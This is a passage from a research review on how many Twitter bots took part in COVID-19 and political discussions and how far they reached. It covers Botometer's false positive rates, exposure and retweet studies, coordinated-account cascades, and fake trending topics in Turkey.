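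### What people found when they looked at the flagged accounts

The direct way to find the false positive rate is to read the flagged accounts. Gallwitz and Kreil began with accounts known to belong to people. In April 2018 Botometer flagged 47 percent of the members of the US Congress on Twitter. A year later it flagged 0.4 percent, possibly because its makers had added them to the training data. In 2019 it also flagged 12 percent of Nobel laureates and 36 percent of the staff of the German news agency dpa. The people on such lists are easy to verify but are not typical of those in a Twitter debate.

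Keller and Klinger reported that 9.9 percent of the followers of German political parties were bots during the 2017 election campaign. Gallwitz and Kreil repeated the procedure in May 2019 with the same cutoff score of 0.76 and got 51.8 percent. They read 109 of the flagged accounts, spread evenly over the range of scores, and found no bots. More than a fifth had tweeted only once, and many others had been inactive for months or years.

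This probably exaggerates the problem for pandemic research. A list of followers includes people who hardly ever tweet, whereas the COVID-19 samples contain only accounts that tweeted about the subject. The other study, by Dunn and colleagues, is a better comparison because it sampled accounts that had tweeted about vaccines between 2017 and 2019. At a cutoff of 0.5, Botometer flagged 197,971 of about 5.1 million accounts, or 3.9 percent. Gallwitz and Kreil checked 121 of the flagged accounts and judged 116 to be people with no sign of automation. The other five included a feed of science jobs and an account that retweeted everything with the hashtag #GreenEnergy. None of the five automatically spread criticism of vaccines. If the 121 are typical, about 3.7 percent of all accounts in the study were people wrongly flagged as bots, and fewer than 0.2 percent were automated accounts correctly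 flagged.

Two studies checked Botometer's results on accounts from the pandemic. *Why do people oppose mask wearing?* (He and colleagues, 2021) drew a random sample of 500 users from the American debate about masks. Botometer flagged 29 of them, or 5.8 percent, but the researchers found no bots among the 500. *Winds of Change* (Poddar, Mondal and colleagues, 2021) identified 675 users who had switched sides on vaccines. Botometer's fourth version, with a cutoff of 0.5, flagged 68 of them, but only one was automated, a false positive rate of about 10 percent.

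These false positive rates are close to the bot shares that researchers reported. Shi and colleagues found that 9.15 percent of accounts scored above 0.5. At the mask study's false positive rate and a sensitivity of 80 percent, the true share would be about 4.5 percent. At the rate from *Winds of Change*, it would be zero. At the mask study's rate and a sensitivity of 40 percent, it would be nearly 10 percent. Nobody has published a hand check of the accounts in Shi and colleagues' sample that would help choose between these estimates, so the bot share in the early English-language discussion could be anywhere from almost zero to somewhat more than the published figure.

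The hand checks may overstate the false positive rate, because somebody reading a profile will recognise a job feed but may well miss a bot that imitates a person carefully. The users in *Winds of Change* are also unusual, since they had all posted at least three tweets about vaccines in each of two periods and changed their minds in between. The mask study is the better guide to ordinary users, though it has only 29 flagged accounts.

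Many of the people wrongly flagged as bots in the mask debate were very active users. If this is common, these errors inflate bots' estimated share of posts even more than their share of accounts, because the wrongly flagged people tweet unusually often. That may explain part of the gap in posting rates that Duan and colleagues found between bots and people.

#### The objection that counting bots is circular

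Gallwitz and Kreil also argue that the whole procedure is circular because choosing a cutoff amounts to assuming how common bots are, so researchers who expect many bots will choose a low cutoff and find many. This is a fair criticism of studies that only count flagged accounts. But a researcher who reads a sample of both flagged and unflagged accounts can estimate the sensitivity and the false positive rate, then use the correction formula without assuming how common bots are. If bots are very rare, this takes a lot of reading, because the unflagged sample has to be large enough to include some bots.

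Their broader conclusion, that research based on Botometer has studied only false positives, goes too far. They did not check the accounts that Botometer rated as human, and by the broad definition of a bot, the five automated accounts in the vaccine sample were correct detections. In their own tests, Botometer also recognised 64 percent of a list of known bots from *New Scientist*. Its scores therefore carried information, even though it counted rare bots badly.

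### The reply from Botometer's makers

Botometer's developers accepted much of this criticism, but suggested that some of the German politicians whom Rauchfleisch and Kaiser had counted as false positives might have automated part of their activity. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked all 27 politicians with scores above 0.76 and found only one who had automated anything; she had her Facebook posts appear automatically on Twitter. Most of the others had hardly tweeted. The two researchers agreed that version 4 was an improvement, but thought it still unclear which kind of bot it was meant to detect.

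Yang and colleagues advise researchers to avoid sorting accounts into bots and humans where possible, and to compare the full distributions of scores between groups instead. If a count is unavoidable, they recommend trying several cutoffs. For accurate work on unfamiliar accounts, they recommend labelling a batch by hand and training a new classifier on it. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser are not persuaded by the advice on distributions because, in their data, samples with identical proportions of bots had differently shaped distributions.

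If the error rates are the same in two groups, subtracting one observed bot share from the other largely cancels the false positives, which is an advantage over estimating a total. The observed difference is then the true difference multiplied by (sensitivity − false positive rate). With a sensitivity of 80 percent and a false positive rate of 10 percent, a true difference of 10 percentage points would appear as 7, so errors would shrink the difference but could not create one.

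The assumption of equal error rates is the weak point, as the COVID-19 results of Antenore and colleagues illustrate. They used their own model, which relied on 19 features from an account's profile and was fast enough for hundreds of thousands of accounts. It labelled about 7 percent of accounts as bots among those tweeting about Wuhan in January 2020, about 10 percent in a general COVID-19 sample from March, and more than 18 percent among those tweeting about Trump in February. Bots may well have been more common in the Trump discussion, but the model could also have mistaken more people for bots there, because political discussions attract people who tweet all day. The accounts it labelled as bots in that discussion wrote 56 percent of the tweets.

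Different tools also find different bots. On the stock accounts, the profile-based model detected 29 percent of the bots and Botometer 93 percent. Martini and colleagues (2021) compared detection methods on political debates and got very different results from each. Agreement between two tools is reassuring only if they were trained on different accounts, and many were trained on the same few public collections.

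Even a single tool gave inconsistent results over time. In Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's daily measurements, 27 percent of the openly declared bots scored above the 0.76 cutoff on some days and below it on others, compared with only 0.6 percent of the American politicians. A list of bots from one week in 2020 may therefore differ from one the same software would have produced a month later.

### The end of access to Twitter's data

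Botometer had to download data from Twitter to score an account. In 2023, after Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter ended free access to its data, and many research projects on bots stopped. According to Elmas's logs, individual users made 79,621 Botometer checks in January 2023, the most in any month. Use then declined as Twitter tightened its rules, falling from about 520 checks a day in June to none by early July.

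Between September 2020 and June 2023, the service received 250.8 million queries about 99.2 million accounts. The 2 percent of users who sent more than 500 queries in a day accounted for 97.5 percent of the queries. Most queries therefore came from bulk scoring, which is how researchers estimated bot shares.

Elmas studied the small remainder, which came from people looking up accounts one at a time. Accounts that several people found suspicious had higher bot scores, and Twitter was more likely to suspend them. This is modest evidence that the scores reflected real differences between accounts. The logs can't be used to estimate the share of bots, because people looked up accounts they already found suspicious. The feedback users left can't be used to estimate an error rate either. Of 5,710 responses, 3,528 labelled the account as human, but many came from people insisting that they themselves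 were not bots, and people who disliked their score had more reason to respond.

Botometer returned in September 2024 as Botometer X, which only provides scores from before the shutdown, so it cannot score newer accounts or estimate the share of bots in a current debate. To do that, researchers would need a new classifier, a hand-labelled sample and current data, which they could buy from X or obtain under the European Union's Digital Services Act. The Act requires large platforms to give researchers access, but at the start of 2024 Yang and colleagues were unsure whether this would work in practice. Bots can also now write fluently enough to mislead the people labelling the sample.

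The pandemic years are easier to revisit because every tweet that researchers collected from Twitter's data service included its author's profile as it stood at the time. A profile-based model can therefore score accounts from 2020 without new data from X. Elmas used an archive of about 1 percent of all public tweets, which runs until January 2023. Checking the results by hand would be harder because some of the accounts have since disappeared.

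## How many people bot posts reached

The number of people who read the bots' posts depends mainly on who followed the bots, who retweeted them and whether the bots replied to anyone prominent. Even an accurate count of bots would not measure this.

Bots can gain followers if their makers work at it. For *Evidence of complex contagion of information in social media*, an experiment published in 2017, researchers built 39 bots that recycled other people's popular tweets and posted at irregular times that followed a human daily rhythm. Whenever somebody followed one bot, the other 38 tried to get that person to follow them too. Together they gained about 25,000 followers, or at least 640 per bot on average. The researchers relied on some users' habit of following back anyone who follows them, so many of these followers may have paid the bots little attention.

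Replies probably mattered less in early 2020, because bots seldom wrote them. Most of the evidence on reach therefore concerns followers and retweets.

### What people could have seen

The clearest evidence on exposure share comes from a study of vaccine tweets posted just before the pandemic. Gallwitz and Kreil later checked the study's flagged accounts by hand. The study's lead researcher, Dunn (2020), argued in *Do Twitter bots spread vaccine misinformation?* that counting posts reveals little about their impact, since a tweet from an account with no followers is not comparable to a major news article. Dunn's team took 53,188 active Twitter users in the United States, looked up whom they followed, and matched those lists against about 21 million tweets about vaccines from January 2017 to December 2019. They counted a tweet as a potential exposure if it came from an account the user followed.

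Over those three years, the median user could have seen 757 tweets about vaccines, 27 tweets critical of vaccines and no tweets from bots. Three quarters of users could have seen at most 12 bot tweets, or about one every three months. A user at the 75th percentile for both bot tweets and vaccine tweets could have seen 12 bot tweets among 4,435 about vaccines, an exposure share of about 0.3 percent. Botometer had flagged 3.9 percent of the accounts that tweeted about vaccines, which is more than ten times that share. The average exposure share may have been higher, because a few users could have followed many bots.

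Potential exposure only approximates what people saw. Nobody reads every tweet from the accounts they follow, but this affects tweets from bots and people alike, so it may not change the exposure share much. The measure also leaves out tweets that users found by searching or that Twitter showed them from accounts they did not follow, a more serious gap that could make the estimate too low. But nearly all the flagged accounts that Gallwitz and Kreil examined belonged to people, so real bots probably reached fewer users than estimated, unless Botometer missed many. Gallwitz and Kreil doubted the list of bots but found the conclusion about low exposure plausible.

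Retweets of bots were concentrated in a small part of the audience. Only 2.1 percent of users ever retweeted a bot's tweet about vaccines, while 36.7 percent retweeted something about vaccines. For 5.8 percent of users, most of the vaccine tweets they could have seen were critical of vaccines. Of this group, 8.8 percent retweeted a bot, and they made up about a quarter of all users who did. These figures may not apply to 2020, when far more people were tweeting about health.

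### Who retweeted whom

Shi and colleagues provide similar evidence from the pandemic, although it covers retweets rather than what people saw. Of the 195,201 tweets they collected, 62,940 were retweeted at least once, for a total of 416,204 retweets. The researchers ran Botometer on both the retweeters and the accounts that posted the tweets, then sorted every retweet into one of four kinds: people retweeting people, bots retweeting people, people retweeting bots, and bots retweeting bots.

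They then weighted the retweets by emotion. Software scored each tweet for anger, anxiety and sadness by counting the words that express each emotion. If 30 people and 5 bots retweeted a tweet with an anger score of 2, it added 60 to the anger total for people and 10 to the total for bots. The published figures are therefore shares of emotion, which could differ from the shares of retweets. They cover only the four topics in which negative words outweighed positive ones. The table gives the results for anger.

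| Topic | People retweeting people | Bots retweeting people | People retweeting bots | Bots retweeting bots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 in the US | 74% | 10% | 12% | 3% |
| Economic impacts | 83% | 10% | 6% | 1% |
| COVID-19 in China | 84% | 12% | 3% | 1% |
| Health risks | 95% | 5% | 0% | 0% |

Across the three emotions and four topics, people retweeting other people accounted for 73 to 95 percent of the emotion passed on. In ten of the twelve combinations, bots passed on more emotion from people than people did from bots, so the bots mainly amplified what people had written. The two amounts were equal for sadness about COVID-19 in the US. For anger on that topic, people passed on more from bots than bots did from people.

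Shi and colleagues conclude that bots "successfully infiltrated and manipulated" the discussion of COVID-19 in the US. That conclusion is too strong for a difference of 12 percent against 10, which a handful of popular tweets could have produced. Some evidence suggests that bots did better on this topic than on others. Bots had written about 14 percent of the anger that people passed on about the US, compared with about 3 percent for China, and they wrote roughly 9 percent of all the tweets. Their tweets about the US were also slightly angrier than people's, which raises the 14 percent figure a little. But some of these "bots" may have been human partisans. The example tweet for this topic ends in hashtags that include #MAGA and a QAnon slogan, which a keen supporter could have written as easily as a bot.

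Zhang and colleagues' data from January 2022 seem to contradict this picture. Bots' tweets averaged about 1,582 retweets and people's about 1,221, although bots were less likely to get replies. These averages are too high for ordinary tweets. They would mean about 72 million retweets for one week's sample of 54,919 tweets, whereas the tweets that Shi and colleagues collected averaged about two each. A likely explanation is that Twitter's data attached the original tweet's retweet count to every retweet of it. If the sample included retweets, an account with no readers that retweeted the president would appear to have written a very popular tweet. The higher average for bots would then mean that they retweeted slightly more popular tweets.

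### Bots as go-betweens

Even if people rarely retweet bots directly, bots could still matter by carrying messages between groups that don't follow each other. Weng and Lin make this argument using a retweet network, a diagram in which each account is a point and a link joins two accounts when one has retweeted the other. They measured how often each account received a retweet, which they treat as direct influence, and how often it lay on the path between others, which they treat as indirect influence. The usual name for the second measure is betweenness, and for an account v it is

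betweenness(v) = sum over all pairs (s, t) of [shortest paths from s to t through v] / [all shortest paths from s to t]

If Ben has retweeted Ana and Cem has retweeted Ben, the only path from Ana to Cem runs through Ben, so Ben's betweenness is 1.

Verified accounts took 22 of the top 30 places in the ranking by retweets received, but few in the ranking by betweenness. Botometer could score 29 of the top 30 accounts by betweenness, and 19 of those (66 percent) scored as bots, compared with 29 percent of the whole sample. Weng and Lin conclude that bots had more indirect influence than people.

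Twitter's data do not show the path a retweet took. Cinelli, Cresci and colleagues (2022) point out in *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* that the data identified only the retweeter and the original author. Suppose Ben retweets Ana's tweet, and Cem sees it because of Ben and retweets it too. The data link Cem to Ana, not to Ben. Ben's betweenness rises above zero only if Cem retweets something Ben wrote, which may have nothing to do with Ana. A high betweenness in this network therefore identifies an account that retweets others and also writes tweets that others retweet, as plenty of active people do.

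The scores are also tiny. The highest was 440.5, about what an account would get by retweeting 21 accounts and being retweeted by 21 others (21 × 21 = 441), in a network with roughly ten billion ordered pairs of accounts. More than 99 percent of accounts scored zero. The network has 100,113 accounts but only 86,453 links, so it must consist of at least 13,660 separate pieces with no paths between them. This is partly because the data are a 1 percent sample. If each link in a two-step path depends on a single retweet, the path appears only when the sample includes both retweets, which happens about once in 10,000 times.

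At least three of the thirty accounts have names that refer to the Indian National Congress, the main opposition party in India at the time. Weng and Lin interpret the list as evidence about the lab-leak debate, but it may reflect Indian politics more. Party supporters who tweet all day would tend to score high on betweenness, and Botometer often flags very active people as bots. The result is compatible with bots acting as go-betweens, but high activity alone could also explain it.

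### Bots, ordinary users and verified accounts

González-Bailón and De Domenico (2021), in *Bots are less central than verified accounts during contentious political events*, avoided the sampling problem by collecting nearly all the tweets about the Yellow Vest protests in France in 2018 and the Catalan independence referendum of 2017. They estimated that they missed fewer than 1 percent of the tweets with relevant hashtags. About 880,000 accounts took part in the French discussion and 630,000 in the Catalan one. They used their own detector instead of Botometer, and it labelled about four in ten accounts as unverified bots. They separately grouped accounts that looked automated but had Twitter's verification badge. These belonged to news organisations, journalists and public figures, and made up less than 1 percent of accounts.

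To test whether a group received more retweets than its size would predict, the researchers repeatedly shuffled the account labels at random and compared the real numbers with the shuffled ones. Bots retweeted others far more than expected by chance but did not receive many more retweets in return. Verified accounts received many more than expected by chance, even after the researchers adjusted for how many followers an account had, how many accounts it followed and how often it retweeted. Bots were only slightly more central than ordinary human accounts.

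That comparison is per account. Verified accounts were so few that they drew only a small fraction of all retweets, and the far more numerous bots interacted with more people in total. Somebody who followed few news organisations could have seen plenty of bot tweets. Four in ten accounts is well above any documented estimate of the bot share from the pandemic, so the bot group probably included many enthusiastic people. This may explain why accounts labelled as bots drew slightly more retweets than those labelled as human. González-Bailón and De Domenico warn that their detector may do worse on unfamiliar accounts.

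They also tested whether bots changed which news outlets people noticed. They ranked French and Spanish outlets by the size of their web audience and again by how many retweets they received during the two events. The two rankings had little in common. Outlets that ranked higher on Twitter than on the web had more bots retweeting them, but they also had more people retweeting them, and bots made up no larger a share of their retweeters. Most outlets had more human retweeters than bot retweeters.

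*Comparative analysis of social bots and humans during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Chang and Ferrara, 2022) used more than 4 billion tweets and labels for more than 5 million users. Liberal bots were more central than people in general, but less important than institutional accounts run by people when the comparison was limited to a small core. Most accounts get few retweets, so it doesn't take much to be more central than the average person. Conservative bots were scarcer than earlier research on politics had suggested, but better than liberal ones at getting people to reply. Chang and Ferrara suggest that people may have mistaken them for humans more often. A reply can also be an insult, so replies show that people noticed the bots but are weak evidence that they agreed.

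In *Social-Cyber Maneuvers During the COVID-19 Vaccine Initial Rollout*, bots were a minority of the top 100 anti-vaccine "super spreaders". They held 15 and then 16 places in the two periods before the rollout, and only 4 afterwards. The paper attributes the drop to the policy against vaccine disinformation that Twitter introduced in mid-December 2020. *Bots’ Activity on COVID-19 Pro and Anti-Vaccination Networks* attributes 4.3 percent of interactions in Spanish-language tweets in favour of vaccination to bots. This is lower than their share of accounts, which the paper gives as 14.31 percent in one place and 6.27 percent in another.

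### Where adding more accounts stops helping

A figure of 50 percent sometimes appears alongside the 2 to 10 percent from the simulations, but it measures something different. It comes from a study by Cinelli and colleagues of coordinated accounts, which may belong to people or bots. They used tweets about the 2019 UK election that Nizzoli and colleagues had collected. They compared which tweets the most active retweeters had shared, giving more weight to obscure tweets, and labelled the accounts in the most similar 1 percent of pairs as coordinated.

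They then took the 49,331 tweets that came from accounts outside this group and were retweeted by at least one coordinated account. Of the 205,277 accounts that retweeted them, 1,192 (about 0.6 percent) were coordinated. For each tweet they reconstructed the cascade, a tree with the author at the top and each retweeter below the account they had retweeted from. Twitter did not record which account that was, so they assumed it was the most recent sharer the retweeter followed. They left retweeters who followed none of the earlier sharers unattached.

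Coordinated accounts had a slight advantage in spreading tweets. They were an average of 1.26 steps from the author, compared with 1.56 for other accounts, and retweeted after about 259 minutes instead of 354. They had an average of 0.61 retweeters directly below them in the cascade, compared with 0.53. They made up a larger share of small cascades than of large ones, which Cinelli and colleagues interpret as a sign that coordination helps a tweet start spreading while ordinary users drive its later spread.

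The 50 percent figure is about how coordinated accounts connect with outsiders. Let x be the coordinated accounts' share of a cascade and y the share of its links that join a coordinated account to an outsider. Cinelli and colleagues fitted this curve:

y = 0.578 × (1 − e^(−3.1x))

When a tenth of the accounts are coordinated, about 15 percent of links are between a coordinated account and an outsider. This share rises to 31 percent when a quarter of the accounts are coordinated, 46 percent at a half and 52 percent at three quarters, so the increase slows as more accounts are coordinated. Cinelli and colleagues conclude that beyond about 50 percent, adding coordinated accounts draws in no further outsiders.

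This is an upper limit on how many accounts are useful, so a campaign does not necessarily need half the accounts to succeed. The curve is steepest near zero, and the paper recommends watching for small groups. In one of its examples, a cascade of 911 accounts, 108 were coordinated, and 82 percent of the outsiders who retweeted were somewhere below them in the tree. In another, a cascade of 20 accounts, 16 were coordinated and no outsiders were below them. The percentage also applies to one tweet's cascade, not to a whole debate. Ten accounts could make up half the retweeters of an obscure tweet while being a negligible share of everyone discussing the election.

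The levelling off may reveal little about influence. The count of links ignores their direction, and the author of every tweet is an outsider. If ten coordinated accounts retweet a politician and nobody else does, every link joins a coordinated account to an outsider, even though the coordinated accounts have drawn in nobody. Chance would also produce a similar curve at first. If accounts linked up at random, the share of links between coordinated accounts and outsiders would be 2x(1 − x), where x is the share of accounts that are coordinated. That gives 18 percent when a tenth of accounts are coordinated, 38 percent at a quarter and a maximum of 50 percent at a half. The fitted curve stays fairly close to this up to the halfway point and clearly diverges only after that.

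### Actual reach compared with the best possible

A cascade may be small because coordinated accounts did badly or because there was little influence to gain. Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior*, tried to separate these explanations. They define influence as the number of outsiders directly below a coordinated account in the cascade tree. An algorithm finds the most influence that the same number of coordinated accounts could have had under any arrangement in the same cascade. Dividing the actual influence by this maximum gives a score from 0 to 1.

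Suppose six people retweet an author directly, and three more retweet from one of the six. If that one is the only coordinated account, it has three outsiders directly below it. The best position is the author's, with six, so the account scores 3/6, or 0.5. If the coordinated account were one of the other five instead, it would score zero.

Di Marco and colleagues applied this to 4,116 of the UK election cascades, each with at least 15 accounts and at least one coordinated one. Some small cascades scored high, but in larger ones with more coordinated accounts, the score settled at about 0.1, meaning the coordinated accounts had about a tenth of the influence they could have had. The method may partly explain the low score. The best arrangement can put a coordinated account in the author's position, but Cinelli and colleagues had kept only tweets by accounts outside the coordinated group.

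The results were different for state-backed influence operations, which Twitter had identified and released data on. For these, the researchers had retweet networks that included ordinary accounts using the same hashtags at the same time. They simulated a message spreading from the operation's accounts. Each account that received the message had a single 30 percent chance of passing it along each of its links. They ran the same simulation from an equal number of accounts at the network's core, which they found by repeatedly removing the least connected accounts, and again from accounts chosen at random.

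The operations' accounts usually did much better than random ones. In most of the Iranian networks and in those from Ecuador and Cuba, they also did better than the accounts at the core, but in the networks from Russia, China and Thailand they generally did worse than the core. Operation accounts made up only about 4 percent of the Cuban network and 5 percent of the Ecuadorian one. Across all the networks, the number of operation accounts had almost no correlation with how well they did relative to the core (r = 0.14), which suggests that their position mattered more than their number.

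Di Marco and colleagues offer two explanations for the contrast with the UK. The coordinated accounts there may have been ineffective, or the detection method may have picked out the wrong ones. The method looks for similar behaviour, which sincere campaigners also show, whereas Twitter itself had identified the state-backed accounts. The simulations also measure potential reach. They assume a 30 percent chance that a message passes along each link, which is far higher than real retweeting rates, though the researchers got consistent results with other probabilities. They also have every operation account share the same message at once, in a network built around the operation, so the actual campaigns probably reached fewer people.

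## Trending lists and how few accounts can fill them

A campaign doesn't need followers or a good position in the retweet network if a sudden burst of posts gets its topic onto a trending list. According to X's *Trends Recommendations*, software splits posts into phrases, drops phrases from accounts it considers unreliable (for example, new accounts with few followers), and counts how often each remaining phrase appears over several lengths of time. It then scores the phrases on these counts and tailors the list to each user. Outsiders do not know the exact formula, but Twitter's engineers wrote in 2017 that they looked for rises above a phrase's normal volume and for a variety of people using it.

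This changes which bot share matters. Suppose a million tweets about the pandemic appear in an hour, and bots wrote 1,000 of them. The bots' share of pandemic tweets is 0.1 percent. If all 1,000 carry the same hashtag, and other accounts used that hashtag 1,000 times in the same hour, the bots' share of the hashtag is 50 percent. In general:

share of the hashtag = share of the whole discussion × (posts in the whole discussion / posts with the hashtag)

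If a discussion contains 1,000,000 tweets and 2,000 of them use a particular hashtag, bots that post 0.1 percent of the discussion can account for 50 percent of the hashtag's tweets by using it in all 1,000 of their own. This doubles the hashtag's volume but increases the volume of the discussion by only about 0.1 percent.

Suppose instead that bots write 100,000 of the million tweets, spread evenly over every hashtag and every hour. Their share of the discussion is a hundred times larger, but they make no hashtag rise faster than usual, and the trending list may look the same as it would without them. The overall bot share of COVID-19 discussion therefore doesn't show whether bots affected the trending list. Estimating that effect requires the bots' share of the posts on one topic while that topic is rising, which none of the pandemic estimates measured.

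Italy offers a rough example from the pandemic. In March 2020 China sent doctors and medical supplies to Rome, and its embassy promoted the hashtag #forzaCinaeItalia ("go China, go Italy"). The Italian magazine Formiche (2020) published an analysis in which the marketing company Alkemy and two partners examined 47,821 tweets. It attributed to bots 46.3 percent of the tweets with that hashtag between 11 and 23 March, and 37.1 percent of those with #grazieCina ("thank you, China"). Mattei and colleagues found that bots wrote only 3 to 4 percent of Italian pandemic tweets in the month from 23 March. Even if bots had written 46.3 percent of all 47,821 tweets, that would be about 22,000, or 1.5 percent of a collection the size of Mattei and colleagues'. The periods barely overlap and the two groups may have identified bots differently, so the comparison only illustrates how bots could write a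 large share of a hashtag's tweets but a small share of the wider discussion.

The effect of the Italian bots is harder to determine. DFRLab's *China exploits Italian coronavirus outbreak to expand its influence* (2020) reports more than 60 million impressions for #forzaCinaeItalia by 3 April, an estimate from the third-party monitoring tool Meltwater. That total includes views of tweets by the embassy and by ordinary users, and it does not show whether the bots put the hashtag on a trending list.

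### Fake trends in Turkey

The best evidence on how few accounts can fill a trending list comes from Turkey, where Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues (2019), in *Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks*, uncovered a trade in fake trends. Astroturfing means faking grassroots support. In this version, one operator used many accounts to post a phrase at the same time and deleted the posts soon afterwards. Twitter's software ignored the deletions, so the phrase stayed on the list after the posts were gone.

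The researchers combined a record of every Turkish trend since July 2013 with an archive of about 1 percent of all public tweets, which included notices of deletion. The posts were easy to recognise because they consisted of random dictionary words, such as "to organize milk frost deposit panel", followed by the phrase being promoted. To confirm that software was behind them, the researchers let an operator take over an account they had created, which then posted and deleted 563 such tweets in six months. They labelled thousands of trends by hand and derived a simple rule from the number of nonsense tweets and the proportion deleted. On 851 labelled trends held back for testing, every trend the rule flagged was fake, and the rule missed about 1 percent of the fakes.

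The researchers applied the rule to the period from June 2015 to September 2019 and found 19,485 fake phrases and 108,682 accounts that had promoted them. In about nine cases out of ten, the deleted tweets made up at least half of the tweets with the phrase before it was listed, so the operators had created the trend rather than just boosted it. About 95 percent of the fake hashtags the researchers could detect reached the list, though this excludes attempts too small to appear in a 1 percent sample.

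The researchers also recorded the top 50 trends every five minutes for eleven weeks in the summer of 2019. The table gives the average daily percentage of phrases that were fake.

| List | Top 5 | Top 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Turkey | 47.5% | 26.7% |
| Worldwide | 13.7% | 19.7% |

These percentages count the different phrases that trended in a day, regardless of how long each stayed on the list. Fake trends lasted longer, with a median of 105 minutes compared with 60 for other trends in the top ten. The percentages are minimums, because the archive contained too few tweets to classify some trends. But they cover only one summer, which included an election rerun in Istanbul. A Turkish betting advertisement on the worldwide list also probably interested few people outside Turkey.

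The researchers identified 33,593 accounts that were active in fake trends in 2019, equal to about 0.3 percent of Turkey's 11.8 million active Twitter users. Even if the archive missed two accounts for every one it caught, the share would be under 1 percent, less than the 2 percent at the low end of the range from the simulations. However, the simulations concern which opinion comes to dominate a debate, and these accounts had only secured places on a trending list.

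*Analyzing Activity and Suspension Patterns of Twitter Bots Attacking Turkish Twitter Trends* (Elmas, 2023), a follow-up study, extended the record to 2022 and raised the total to 212,916 accounts. A single trend needed far fewer accounts. The study describes how 200 bots pushed a phrase accusing Elon Musk of ruining Twitter to first place in Turkey and eighth worldwide.

It also covers the pandemic, when fake trends became less common. They made up an average of 47 percent of Turkey's top five trends in the summer of 2019 and 21 percent in 2020, falling from 25 percent in May 2020 to 11 percent in November. Elmas suggests that Twitter may have been blocking the bots, or that lockdown had reduced demand. The average rose to 30 percent for January to November 2021. The published figures do not sort the fake trends from 2020 and 2021 by subject, so it is unclear how many concerned COVID-19.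 In 2019, about a third of the fake phrases were illicit advertisements, mostly for betting sites, and 12 percent were political. The same groups of accounts promoted rival parties, which suggests that operators were selling a service.

#### What the deletions hid from researchers

The usual estimates of bot share miss most bots of this kind. Of the accounts that were still on Twitter in early 2023, 87 percent had looked inactive for at least a month while taking part in fake trends. Botometer based its scores on the tweets it could find, so these accounts would have looked dormant, and some belonged to real people whose logins the operators had stolen. Anyone who collected tweets after the event would have found only those that people posted once the phrase was on the trending list.

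On 3 September 2018, bots pushed #SuriyelilerDefolsun ("Syrians get out") onto Turkey's trending list, setting off a public controversy. At least five academic studies mistakenly attributed the hashtag to the public because the original tweets were no longer available.

Later activity is not much help in identifying a fake trend either. Gopalakrishnan, Hossain and colleagues (2025) collected fake trends from the months before Turkey's 2023 election for *Large Engagement Networks for Classifying Coordinated Campaigns and Organic Twitter Trends*. They mapped who had retweeted, replied to or quoted whom in 179 campaigns and 135 ordinary trends. Machine-learning methods designed for networks were only mediocre at telling the two apart, as one would expect if people who join a fake trend behave much as they do in a real one.

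### What a place on the list adds

Getting a phrase onto the trending list is of little use if nobody responds to it. The response to the list is hard to measure because topics usually trend for reasons that would also prompt tweets without it. If tweets about a lockdown increase after it starts trending, the cause could be the list, friends' tweets or the lockdown itself.

In *Effects of Algorithmic Trend Promotion*, Schlessinger, Garimella and colleagues (2023) studied fake trends, which had no outside event behind them. They used 418 Turkish hashtags from July 2019, collected by Elmas and colleagues, and 75 hashtags from India's 2019 general election. The Indian campaigns relied on human volunteers for the ruling BJP, who arranged through WhatsApp groups to post prepared tweets together. In both countries, the researchers knew which tweets belonged to the campaign and could exclude them.

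That left tweets from people who had picked up the hashtag on their own. If somebody they followed had already used it, the researchers assumed they had seen it there. If nobody had, they assumed the person had found it on the trending list. They then modelled the number of tweets in the second group, Y, before and after the hashtag was listed:

log E(Y) = a + λD + τt + γDt + βN + h

D is 0 before the hashtag is listed and 1 afterwards, t is time, N is the number of tweets from people who had seen the hashtag through their contacts, and h is a constant for each hashtag. The model assumes that without the listing, the number of tweets would have continued on its earlier path. Listing multiplies the expected number of tweets by e^λ, and γ shows whether the effect grows or fades.

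Listing raised the number of new tweets by 60 to 130 percent within five minutes, which corresponds to a λ between about 0.47 and 0.83. This was only roughly one extra tweet a minute, because few people had been using the hashtags before. In Turkey, entering the top ten added about 4 percent more, which was not statistically significant. The effect faded quickly. Tweets had been increasing before the hashtag was listed, but after the initial jump the increase stopped or reversed.

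Even if the effect had not faded, one extra tweet a minute over the 105 minutes a typical fake trend lasted would add about 105 tweets, while the median Turkish hashtag in the study had 693. Schlessinger and colleagues conclude that the list "might not be such a powerful agenda setting tool" and that most people took up hashtags through the accounts they followed.

The estimate may be too low. Once a BJP account with millions of followers used a hashtag, the method counted all those followers as having seen it, even if they had found it on the trending list. It also credited the network with tweets from people who had heard of the hashtag from someone who found it on the list. On the other hand, Twitter's ranked timeline showed people tweets from accounts they did not follow, and the method would credit some of those discoveries to the list. Dean Eckles, one of the researchers, was a paid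 consultant to Twitter while they were revising the paper, though readers can check the reasoning.

A more important limitation is that the study counted only tweets that used the hashtag. Reading the phrase on the list, clicking on it and searching for it elsewhere are also forms of public attention, but the data don't include them. Many people could therefore have seen the phrase even if it gained only one extra tweet a minute.

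The trending list reached new kinds of people. In India, only 2.5 percent of the users had apparently found a hashtag on the list, and they tended to be less active and less well connected than the rest. But about 40 percent of their followers were exposed to the hashtag through them, compared with 20 percent for users who had found it through their contacts. For a party whose hashtags mostly circulate among its own supporters, this wider reach may matter more than the extra tweets. Some of the Indian campaigns also got coverage in national news outlets, according to Tech Policy Press' *Researchers detail manipulation of Twitter in 2019 Indian election*.

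Pournaki and Olbrich (2026), in *High prevalence of antagonizing rhetoric in trending topics on Twitter/X*, found that about a third of tweets in German trending topics between April 2021 and July 2023 portrayed an opponent as an enemy or attacked them personally, a higher proportion than in a random sample of German tweets. They used a language model to classify more than 17 million tweets and corrected for its errors with tweets they had labelled by hand. The study did not separate bots from people, so it cannot show how much of this rhetoric came from bots.

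A group of bots may reach almost nobody if it doesn't post in a burst that gets a topic onto the trending list. In August 2026 X announced that it had found 200,000 Chinese bot accounts, 200 of which had posted against AI data centres in the United States (TechRadar, *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm*). *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* (Stan, 2026) reported that a Clemson University researcher checked the accounts and found that most had no engagement. The Turkish phrase about Musk had reached first place with 200 accounts.

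### What the platforms changed

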